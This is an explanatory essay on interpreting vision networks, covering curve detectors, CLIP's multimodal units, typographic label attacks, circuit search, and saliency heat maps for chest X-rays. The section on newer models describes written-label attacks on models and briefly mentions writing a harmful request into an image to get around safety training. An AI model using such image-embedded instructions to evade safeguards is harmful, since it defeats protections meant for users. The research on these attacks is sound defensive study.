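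Drawings can also mislead. In tests with drawn curves, unit 406 in the next layer seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also gave puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues think of it as a detector of tilted circles.

The synthesised images also contain small lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call "combing". The same lines appear for curve detectors in other networks, and their cause has not been settled. They could come from the spokes of wheels or the marks around a clock face, or they could be a side effect of how the network builds its detectors.

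### Writing the weights by hand

*Curve Circuits* (2021), a follow-up by much the same team, explains how the weights produce this behaviour. Early filters that detect edges feed units that detect short lines, which feed units for longer lines and small curves. A curve detector gives positive weights to lines and small curves that lie along its preferred curve and match its angle at each point. The ten detectors are almost rotated copies of one another, so someone who understands one needs to learn little more to understand the rest.

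Olah used this account to write a replacement, which Cammarata extended. A small program set about 50,000 weights, for hundreds of units over five layers, without copying the trained values. The handmade detectors responded to drawn curves roughly as the originals did across a range of angles and radii, but they worked less well with varied colours and textures. The account therefore explains the units' response to shape better than their tolerance of changes in colour and texture.

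This is a demanding test because a vague or mistaken account of the weights would be unlikely to produce a working detector. But different programs can detect the same curves, so a working detector doesn't show by itself that InceptionV1 works the same way. That conclusion also depends on finding the same pattern in the trained weights.

Most of this evidence doesn't depend on synthesised images. The sorted photographs, the rotations and the drawings require only the unit's activations. The evidence from the weights partly depends on them, because the researchers used synthesised images to learn much of what they knew about the units in earlier layers. In principle, they could have worked upwards from the first layer, whose filters anyone can see directly. The pictures mainly saved time, since Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics of the curve units at first glance.

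They infer from this that a quick look is usually enough. A synthesised image shows what can cause a response, real photographs show what does so in practice, and together they are strong evidence of a unit's main function. For the curve units, months of further work confirmed the first impression. But these units were unusually easy to study, and a deeper unit that responds to dogs can't be tested with drawings that vary only in angle and radius. The researchers found curve detectors in every vision network they had explored in detail, which is good evidence that they are common but much weaker evidence that first impressions of other units are right.

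### A unit for Spider-Man

CLIP is a network with one part that processes images and another that processes text. OpenAI trained the two parts to give matching outputs for an image and its caption. To classify a photograph, a user writes a list of possible labels, and CLIP picks the label whose output best matches the photograph's. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image part, mostly in a convolutional version.

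Their best-known example is unit 244 in the second-to-last layer. It responds to photographs of spiders and people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". They call such units multimodal, and compare them to neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. By contrast, a unit in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

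The first clue came from dataset examples, the photographs and drawings that excited each unit most. Michael Petrov and Goh noticed that one unit's examples all had to do with Spider-Man. Synthesised images were harder to use, because a single image tends to show only one of the things a unit responds to, or to mix several into a nonsensical picture. The researchers therefore added a term that steered the search for an image towards a theme such as faces, logos or text.

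A search steered towards text tends to produce text, so letters in the picture are weak evidence that the unit responds to writing. The particular word is more informative. For a unit associated with South Africa, the search produced "Imbewu", the name of a South African television drama. The researchers had to look the word up, so they could not have steered the search towards it. They also tested units without synthesising pictures, by rendering English words as images and recording which words activated each unit.

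Goh and colleagues sampled 50 units from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable and another 18% to respond to several unrelated things, each of which they could interpret. They could not explain the remaining 6%. These figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of pictures, photographs and words, and with so small a sample, the share of interpretable units across the whole layer could easily be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

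For at least one unit, the strongest activations were a poor guide to what it usually responded to. Goh and colleagues hand-labelled more than 400 images for a unit associated with East Africa, without seeing how strongly each image activated it. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations were much more common and seemed to relate mostly to people's ethnicity. Someone who saw only a synthesised image, or only the photographs that activated the unit most strongly, would probably have missed its most common response and the bias that could come with it.

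Some of CLIP's abilities also have no single unit that researchers could turn into a picture. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but its researchers found no San Francisco unit or simple combination of "California" and "city" units.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

If the same units respond to a thing and to its written name, writing the wrong name on an object should change how CLIP classifies it. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had already noticed that it was learning to read. When the team found that CLIP used text to classify images, Radford proposed testing this prediction.

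The researchers put misleading handwritten labels on everyday objects. When they stuck a piece of paper labeled "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. According to Gizmodo, its confidence was higher than when it correctly classified the apple without the paper.

To measure how often such labels work, Goh and colleagues automatically added text to photographs, in the same eight places on each one. For a photograph of a meerkat covered in the word "iPod", CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. For a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP's best guess was the right breed, at 17.5%. After the researchers added the word "pizza", CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%.

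They then tested several texts, adding each one to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counting how often the target class became the top answer. The text changed only about 7–8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made "waste container" the top answer 95.4% of the time. "Shark" produced "great white shark" 62.2% of the time, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" 46.5%, and a row of dollar signs produced "piggy bank" 36.4%.

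Some of these texts came from trying short class names one by one, which takes no knowledge of the units. "Trash", "meow" and the dollar signs came from looking for units sensitive to particular text. For instance, one unit that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and "$". Searching through class names would not have suggested dollar signs, so in this case studying the units led to a specific, correct prediction.

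The results do not establish that this one unit causes the error. The dollar signs excite it, but they may also excite other units, and researchers could separate its effect from theirs only by changing its activation directly.

It is also debatable whether CLIP got the apple wrong. CLIP learned to match images to captions, and the caption of a photograph with a large "iPod" sign in it could well mention an iPod. In informal tests on a few pictures, more explicit labels that mention both the writing and the fruit fixed some of the errors, so CLIP may well retain the information that there is an apple. However, the success rates for the added text come from a simple classifier that the researchers trained on CLIP's activations to name ImageNet classes. Ambiguous captions explain those errors less convincingly, because this classifier did not choose among captions.

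### The same weakness in newer models

*SCAM* (2025) tests the problem on 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". Each model had to choose between the object and the word. For comparison, the researchers covered the writing in the note's own colour. Across 99 models like CLIP, writing on the note lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The researchers also tested seven models that combine a vision network with a language model and answer questions in words.

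| Model | Accuracy with the writing covered | Accuracy with the writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one of OpenAI's larger versions | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion weights | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion weights | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion weights | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

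Guessing would be right half the time, so OpenAI's CLIP did worse than guessing when the writing was visible. The LLaVA models use this version of CLIP as their vision network. The larger one did much better, which suggests that a stronger language model can partly make up for the fault. But the 90-billion-weight Llama model did worse than the larger LLaVA, so size alone does not explain the differences. Among the CLIP-like models, the drop had no clear relation to size, but it did to training data. One design scored from 68% to 92%, depending on the dataset it was trained on.

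GPT-4o lost less than three points, but the version tested dates from August 2024, so the figures do not describe the leading models of late 2026. Researchers still treated the problem as current in 2026. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies it in household robots that use CLIP to find objects. A wrong label could lead such a robot to pick up the wrong thing. *QuISE* (2026) describes how text in an image can also act as an instruction. In one attack, people wrote a harmful request into an image to get around safety training that applied to typed text.

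Other researchers have traced the fault to particular parts of the network. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports adding wrong labels to ImageNet photographs and training simple classifiers to read them from CLIP's activations. At the last layer, the classifiers identified the written word more than 99% of the time in vision transformers of every size tested. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) changes the components that carry most of the information about words. This made classification more robust without retraining, and it also helped several newer models that answer questions about images. Changing a component tests whether it contributes to the error, which the dollar-sign experiment did not do.

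### Circuits that still do the task

The curve detectors' circuit took months of study by people. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, let software search for circuits in vision transformers. They treat a network as a set of components joined by connections, and define a circuit as any subset of the connections. A circuit is faithful if the network performs a task nearly as well when only those connections carry the relevant information:

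performance of the whole network − performance of the circuit ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest loss the researchers will accept. This kind of faithfulness differs from that of a picture, because a circuit can meet the definition without anyone understanding what it does.

To find a circuit for "zebra", the method starts with photographs of zebras that the network labels correctly, and a copy of each in which software has replaced the zebra with plausible background. It runs both versions through the network, then goes through the connections one at a time, replacing each connection's value from the zebra photograph with its value from the copy. It leaves the connection out of the circuit if the score for "zebra" hardly changes, and keeps it otherwise.

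On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections gave almost perfect accuracy on their class. They were about ten times smaller than equally accurate circuits from the best competing method. Because the altered photographs keep their backgrounds, the search favours connections that carry information about the animal rather than the savannah.

The accuracy figure covers only photographs of the chosen class, so it doesn't show whether the zebra circuit would also classify a horse as a zebra. Żukowska and colleagues report that combining the circuits for two classes lets the network tell those classes apart without more training, which partly addresses this concern.

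They also searched for circuits behind the written-label errors in a version of CLIP, using 13 words that had proved effective in changing its answer. For each component in a circuit, they averaged the difference between its activations with and without the text to get a direction *v*. They then removed part of that direction from each new activation *h*:

h − α · max(c, 0) · v

Here *c* measures how far *h* points along *v*, and α sets the strength of the change. With one large word on each photograph, the share of images that CLIP labelled with the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy on photographs without text fell slightly, from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the text ran around the border instead, accuracy fell more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

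The researchers reported results at the strength that reduced errors by about 90%, which makes the fall in errors less impressive. The small loss of accuracy for the large word is more informative. Making the same change to random connections did not have this effect, so the circuits do seem to carry the information about the text. The repair was incomplete, though, as accuracy on photographs with the large word rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, still below the accuracy on photographs without text.

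Searches on different photographs of the same class also found somewhat different circuits. Any two of these circuits shared 60–80% of their combined connections. At 60%, two circuits with 100 connections each would share 75. Żukowska and colleagues think that the network has several overlapping ways to do the same task, and that a search returns one plausible circuit out of many. If so, a faithful circuit shows one set of connections that is enough for the task, but the network may normally use others as well.

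The circuits also don't show what information passes along each connection. Żukowska and colleagues suggest finding this out by examining the individual neurons involved, but researchers would once more have to work out what each neuron responds to.

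## Chest X-rays: heat maps offered as reasons

Researchers who suspect that CLIP relies on the writing stuck to an apple can test this on a thousand photographs, but a doctor has to decide whether to trust a network's answer about one patient, often with little more than the X-ray, a score and a heat map. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study using X-rays of the arm and shoulder, says the map should help the person reading the X-ray see whether the answer relates to the appropriate part of the image or to a part that looks wrong or irrelevant. A patient might get the same map as a reason, although the AI Act's right to an explanation would often not apply.

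This check works only if the map marks the pixels that produced the answer, and if wrong answers tend to come from parts of the image that a doctor would recognize as the wrong place to look. Researchers have tested both conditions, and the results for the second are discouraging.

### Two ways to make the map

In the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, the brightest pixels are those where a slight change would affect the score most. The map doesn't show the direction of the effect, so a doctor can't tell whether darkening a bright spot would raise or lower the score for pneumonia. The maps still locate objects well enough that Simonyan and colleagues used them as a starting point for outlining objects automatically, without training a separate network.

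A gradient can also miss the feature that produced the answer, because it is a slope. Suppose a network's score rises by one point for each unit of shadow in the lung, up to three points, and then stays level. An X-ray with five units of shadow scores three points, but the slope at that level is zero, so the map is dark where the shadow is. A variant called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a path from a blank image to the real one. In this example, the slope is 1 for the first three fifths of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.6. Multiplying that by the five units of shadow gives 3, the number of points the shadow contributed.

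*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method that medical studies use most often. It works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used it on a convolutional network whose last such layer has 1,024 channels, each a grid of 10 × 10 activations. The steps are:

1. Run the X-ray through the network and keep the activations *A* of that layer.
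2. Compute the gradient of the class score *S* with respect to each of these activations.
3. Average the gradients within each channel *k* to get the channel's weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where *Z* is the number of positions in the grid.
4. At each position, multiply each channel's activation by its weight, add up the results and replace negative totals with zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
5. Stretch the grid to the size of the X-ray and lay it on top.

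For example, if a layer has only two channels and four positions, and the gradients average 0.5 in the first channel and −0.4 in the second, the map is as follows.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted total | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper right | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Lower left | 1 | 3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Lower right | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The heat map is brightest in the upper left. The upper right and lower left are blank, although both lowered the score, so a doctor sees only the evidence for the finding.

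In many networks, including this convolutional one, the final step averages each channel over the grid and takes a weighted sum. For these networks, Chapagai and colleagues point out that the totals, before the negative ones are set to zero, add up to the class score minus a constant (1.1 in the example). The map is therefore a rearrangement of the score, not an independent check on it. It is faithful in the limited sense that it correctly shows how much each position in the last layer contributed. It is less certain where in the X-ray the evidence lies, because each position covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels on the stretched map but its activations depend on a much larger area.

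### Comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines

If a network bases its diagnosis of a tumour on the tumour itself, its heat map should mark the tumour. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested whether seven widely used methods marked the right areas for ten conditions. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* lists lung lesions, oedema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around them) among the conditions. Radiologists outlined the findings on X-rays from Stanford, and a second group of radiologists marked the same X-rays independently to show how well people agree with the outlines. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best of the seven methods, but every method did significantly worse than the second group. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings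 that were small or had complicated shapes.

Chapagai and colleagues used the same outlines with newly trained networks. For 520 findings, they checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline. It did for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, their point fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

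The hit rate varied widely between findings. The convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, but hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time on X-rays from Hanoi. An enlarged heart is a big target near the middle of the image, so a high hit rate for it is not very impressive.

A miss can have several explanations. Suppose a patient has a small tumour in the left lung and the network reports a tumour, but the brightest spot on the heat map is on the shoulder. The map may be wrong, and the network did use the tumour. Or the network may have used something on the shoulder, in which case the map is accurate and useful to a doctor because it reveals a flaw in the network. Comparing the map with the outline of the tumour can't distinguish between these cases.

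Part of the gap arises because a network can also miss a tumour altogether, and then there is no reason for its map to mark one. When the convolutional network had itself flagged the finding, its maps hit the outlines on the Stanford X-rays 68.7% of the time, compared with 54.1% for all outlined findings. The transformer's rate was lower for findings it had flagged, at 15.1% compared with 36.8% for all of them. Its Grad-CAM maps also agreed poorly with two other kinds of heat map, so Grad-CAM itself may be at fault. And an outline shows where the disease is, but other parts of the X-ray can also be legitimate evidence for it. A large effusion can push the heart sideways, for instance, and a network could reasonably use the heart's position.

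### Randomising the weights

One way to identify a bad heat map is to deliberately damage the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map which explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of a network trained on ImageNet with random numbers in 17 stages, from the last layers back to the first, and made new maps after each stage. They also ran the test on smaller networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and clothing.

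The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when parts of the network were made random. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM together, also failed. This fits the argument of Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation largely recovers the input image. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced strikingly similar pictures. On an X-ray, such a map would probably trace the ribs and the borders of the lungs, and could look convincing.

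Integrated gradients and a method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value both gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, but the pattern of positive and negative values soon disappeared. Both methods multiply by the image itself, so the image shows through regardless of the gradient.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. A network trained this way has not learned what each digit looks like, yet its guided backpropagation map for a zero still showed positive importance across most of the digit.

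Grad-CAM passed the test, but less clearly on structural similarity, one measure of how alike two maps are. On that measure, its maps for the ImageNet network stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Chapagai and colleagues got a clearer result when they repeated the test on their own X-ray networks using rank correlation. Randomising only the final classification layer reduced the correlation between the old and new maps to 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.125 for the transformer.

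### What passing and failing are worth

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. When a photograph contains one centred object, the correct map marks that object. An untrained network may also respond to the object, since there is little else in the picture, so its map could resemble the correct one even if the method is sound.

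Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should change once the network is trained. In one, each image combined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both pictures when the network was untrained, but only the espresso after training, so it passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that a map should depend on the network, but they argue that the test, when done carefully, may be too easy to pass to tell good methods from bad ones.

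A chest X-ray resembles the espresso and baboon images in that it shows many structures, only some of which bear on the finding. So a method's failure on ImageNet photographs does not show that it would fail on X-rays. But the original concern remains, because the paired pictures show only that guided backpropagation can depend on training, and someone using it on ordinary photographs needs to know that it does so on those photographs.

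Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a useless method can get an excellent score. Structural similarity contains the factor

(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance (how far they rise and fall together) and *C* is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and *C* is 0.01, identical maps give 1. Two maps of unrelated random dots have a covariance of zero, which gives 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A program that ignored the network and drew new dots each time would therefore pass easily. Gradient maps are noisy, and Binder and colleagues think this is partly why they do so well.

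Their other objection is that randomising the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers barely respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can make little use of it, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases, so the maps before and after randomisation should look somewhat similar. Binder and colleagues found this pattern when they randomised the upper part of a VGG-16.

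They also ranked the methods by blurring the parts of an image that each map marked as important and recording the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient on this test, whereas the randomisation test had ranked the gradient higher.

The objection about early layers is convincing for maps that change only a little when the last layers are randomised. It can't explain why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same after every layer had been randomised, since no trained layers were left. Guided backpropagation may have done well in the blurring test partly because objects have many edges, so a map of edges is a decent guide to what to blur. Failing the full randomisation test on a given kind of image is still a good reason not to use a method on such images, but passing it is weak evidence that the method's maps are right.

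### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

In 2020, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network and used heat maps to investigate what it had learned. Their first collection of X-rays resembled those used in the published work. Its 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from websites and figures in scientific papers, while its 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore separate the two groups perfectly using any consistent difference between the sources, even one with no medical relevance.

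DeGrave and colleagues built a second collection from one region of Spain, then trained networks on each collection and tested them on both. They measured the chance that a network gives a random positive X-ray a higher score than a random negative one; guessing would give 0.5. On new X-rays from the training collection, this chance was about 0.99, but on the other collection it fell to between 0.70 and 0.76, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

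The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also often highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, arrows, and laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. The style of the letters differed between the sources, and the arrows appeared only in the positive images, many of which came from published figures.

To confirm that the letters mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. Giving the positive X-ray the negative one's letter lowered its log odds of COVID-19 from 10.00 to 4.37, which cuts the odds by a factor of nearly 280. The network would still have put the probability at almost 99%, so the letter did not decide the answer on this X-ray. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the shoulders towards the top of a negative X-ray also raised its odds of COVID-19,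 which suggests that the network was using how patients were positioned.

Heat maps succeeded here. The drop in accuracy at new hospitals showed that something was wrong, and the maps suggested what it was. Tests at new hospitals can also miss a shortcut that works at both the original and the new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in either collection, so a COVID-19 detector could rely on these cues without an obvious loss of accuracy.

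A doctor with one patient is much less able to spot a shortcut than the researchers were. Janizek says in a 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School that a network may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images". The researchers also suspected a shortcut from the start because of how the earlier teams had collected their data.

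Different kinds of heat map can also highlight different features. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compares two kinds for correct COVID-19 diagnoses. Grad-CAM consistently marked clinically relevant regions, often the lower lungs and the borders of the heart. The finer gradient maps marked similar regions, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations. A doctor who had only the Grad-CAM maps could easily have missed that these extra features may have influenced the diagnosis.

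### Finding a shortcut without a hint

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when people, unlike DeGrave and colleagues, don't know roughly what to look for. They trained a network to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, after pasting the hospital tag "MGH" onto the X-rays of every child in the training set who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding a cue such as this tag changed its answer to the class paired with the cue more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

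The gradient map marked the tag when the network relied on it, but also tended to mark it when the network ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar each map was to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The gradient map scored 0.65 for the network with the shortcut and 0.56 for the sound one. In a parallel test with dog breeds, the sound network's map scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. A bright spot on a tag is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut unless someone follows it up, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the letters.

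A heat map can't mark a tag that isn't in the X-ray, so an engineer who checked only X-rays without tags would get no direct clue that the network relies on tags. The methods did even worse when the cue was a blurred background, which is hard to see even in the original image.

The same team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told some of them in advance what false cues the network might use. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, which average the gradient over several noisy copies of an image. Others saw scores for how much the network depended on named concepts, or the training images that had influenced it most. A control group saw only the network's answers. The table gives the median ratings.

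| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Heat maps made people more cautious about the faulty network, lowering their median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Adding a warning did not lower it further. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores leaned towards rejecting the network. Someone has to name the suspicious concept before it can be scored, so the scores would not have revealed an unexpected shortcut either.

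The participants were judging dogs and were not radiologists. A radiologist would see more quickly that a hospital tag has nothing to do with bone age, but expertise would help less with a cue that nobody can see. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason for hope. It proposes a way to compare explanation methods, and by that comparison some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

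### Readers and new hospitals in 2026

Some recent studies of doctors look much more favourable. In the 2026 study *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without heat maps and then with Grad-CAM heat maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. The maps were also better than those for chest X-rays, with the brightest point falling on the lesion 91% of the time.

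Every radiologist had already seen the images once, so the second look itself, rather than the heat maps, may account for some of the improvement in accuracy and speed. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* uses a similar order for air trapped around the lung. Six intensive-care doctors recorded a diagnosis for each X-ray and then immediately reviewed it with a heat map. Separating the two effects would require some readers to look twice without a heat map.

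A reader study is also a weak test of safety if the network is nearly always right, because a map that simply encourages doctors to agree with the network will then improve their accuracy. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians that covers the harder case, where the network is wrong. Explanations did not make up for the harm done by a systematically biased model.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, another study from 2026, surgeons gave heat maps the lowest average score of the explanations they tried. One objected that a map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others said the maps highlighted the most obvious anatomy more than the neighbouring areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

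Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were wrong. The researchers compared heat maps with the networks' confidence to see whether the maps could help to pick out the wrong findings.

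For each map, they divided the share of its brightness that fell on the chest by the share of the image the chest filled. If 90% of the brightness falls on a chest that fills 60% of the image, the result is 1.5. For the convolutional network, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether the flag was right or wrong. This makes sense if a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles disease.

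In Hanoi, 56.6% of this network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced that to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose maps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, choosing by heat map slightly raised the share of wrong flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%. The researchers also built an error detector at the training hospital that combined confidence with the heat map. For the convolutional network, the detector learned to count a concentrated map as slight evidence of an error. In Hanoi, flags with such maps were more often right, so adding the heat map made the detector worse at finding errors there.

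The measure is crude because it checks only whether a map falls on the chest. It would penalise a network for using a letter beside the shoulder, but not for mistaking a rib for a tumour, an error a radiologist might notice at once. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps, so their results are strongest as evidence against automatic checks and against the idea that a sensible-looking map makes an answer safe.

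The most serious failure that Chapagai and colleagues report would have been hard to catch with any heat map. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked patients with oedema well above those without it, but the cut-off chosen at the training hospital was far too high for the new X-rays, so the network detected 0.8% of the cases, compared with 42.4% at the training hospital. They recommend that a hospital adjust the cut-offs on its own patients before using a network, and think that labelled X-rays are better used for this than for calibrating heat maps.

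## Experiments on people: predicting a network from its pictures

Someone who understands a unit from its picture should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Doctors who use an X-ray network rarely make such predictions, because they see the network's answer with the heat map. In an experiment, researchers can hide the answer, ask people to guess it and count the correct guesses.

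Asking people to predict a network from its pictures is a stricter test than asking whether the pictures make sense to them. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students looked at pictures of features and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each feature was interpretable. A student with the wrong idea of a feature could still answer "Yes".

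### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believed was the first prediction test on units in a network's middle layers. Each trial tested participants on one channel of InceptionV1. They saw two photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one with the stronger activation. As a guide, nine reference images that strongly activated the channel appeared on one side of the screen, and nine that activated it least on the other. The reference images were synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization* in some blocks of trials and were photographs in others, and some blocks had no reference images. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been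 right.

Ten people took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. Guessing would be right half the time, and without reference images they did little better. With synthesised images as references they were right 82% of the time, so people can learn something from these images about how a unit responds to photographs. With photographs as references, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster.

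The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, 72% against 91%. The 10 who had experience with convolutional networks did about as well as the 13 who did not, so such experience does not seem to help people read these pictures.

Borowski and colleagues also checked whether researchers had published unusually clear examples. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment had been hand-picked as interpretable. People did slightly better on these, but the difference was significant only when the team analysed synthesised images and photographs together. With nine hand-picked channels and ten people, the team could easily have missed a moderate difference.

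Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as a guide to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images. That is a good answer if the aim is faithfulness in the stronger sense.

The synthesised images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the synthesis early, at the activation level that photographs produce, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

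### Causes and things that accompany them

*Feature Visualization* had given a reason to expect the opposite result. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the rest of the face, so photographs that activate a unit may not show whether it responds to the eyes or to the face. A search that starts from noise should add the face only if the face raises the activation. According to the article, the search therefore "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

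The causes in question are causes of the activation, so by this standard the arms on Google's dumbbells belonged in the picture.

If synthesised images show people what causes a channel to activate, those people should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, using 18 channels from nine layers of InceptionV1. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel, made two copies of each, and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels, about 16% of the image, in each copy. They placed the square to minimise the channel's activation in one copy and maximise it in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. For a channel that responds to dogs' heads, the right choice is the copy in which the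 head is still visible.

The researchers recruited 323 people online, and each person saw only one kind of reference image. The analysis included 50 people for each kind, all of whom had passed checks on attention and understanding. Without any reference images, people were right 60% of the time. With synthesised images, they were right 68% of the time according to the paper's abstract and 67% according to its results section. They were right 66–67% of the time with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important square. Every kind of reference image improved accuracy significantly, and the differences between kinds were not significant.

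Simple rules that ignored the pictures would have worked nearly as well. Always picking the copy in which the main object was less covered would have been right about 63% of the time, and so would always picking the copy in which the square covered the plainer area. People who saw the pictures did about four percentage points better than that.

Careless answers are unlikely to explain the result. Two of the researchers did all the trials themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier choice between two photographs with 260 people online, who were right 84% of the time with photographs and 65% with synthesised images. This shows that an online experiment could detect a difference between the two kinds of image.

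The experiment is good evidence that synthesised images do not help people understand causes better than photographs do, at least when the cause is a large part of the image. It is weaker evidence about finer distinctions, because a square that covers a dog's eyes will often cover much of its face too, and someone who knew that only the eyes mattered would have little chance to use that knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that squares of a fixed size limit how precisely they could cover the important part.

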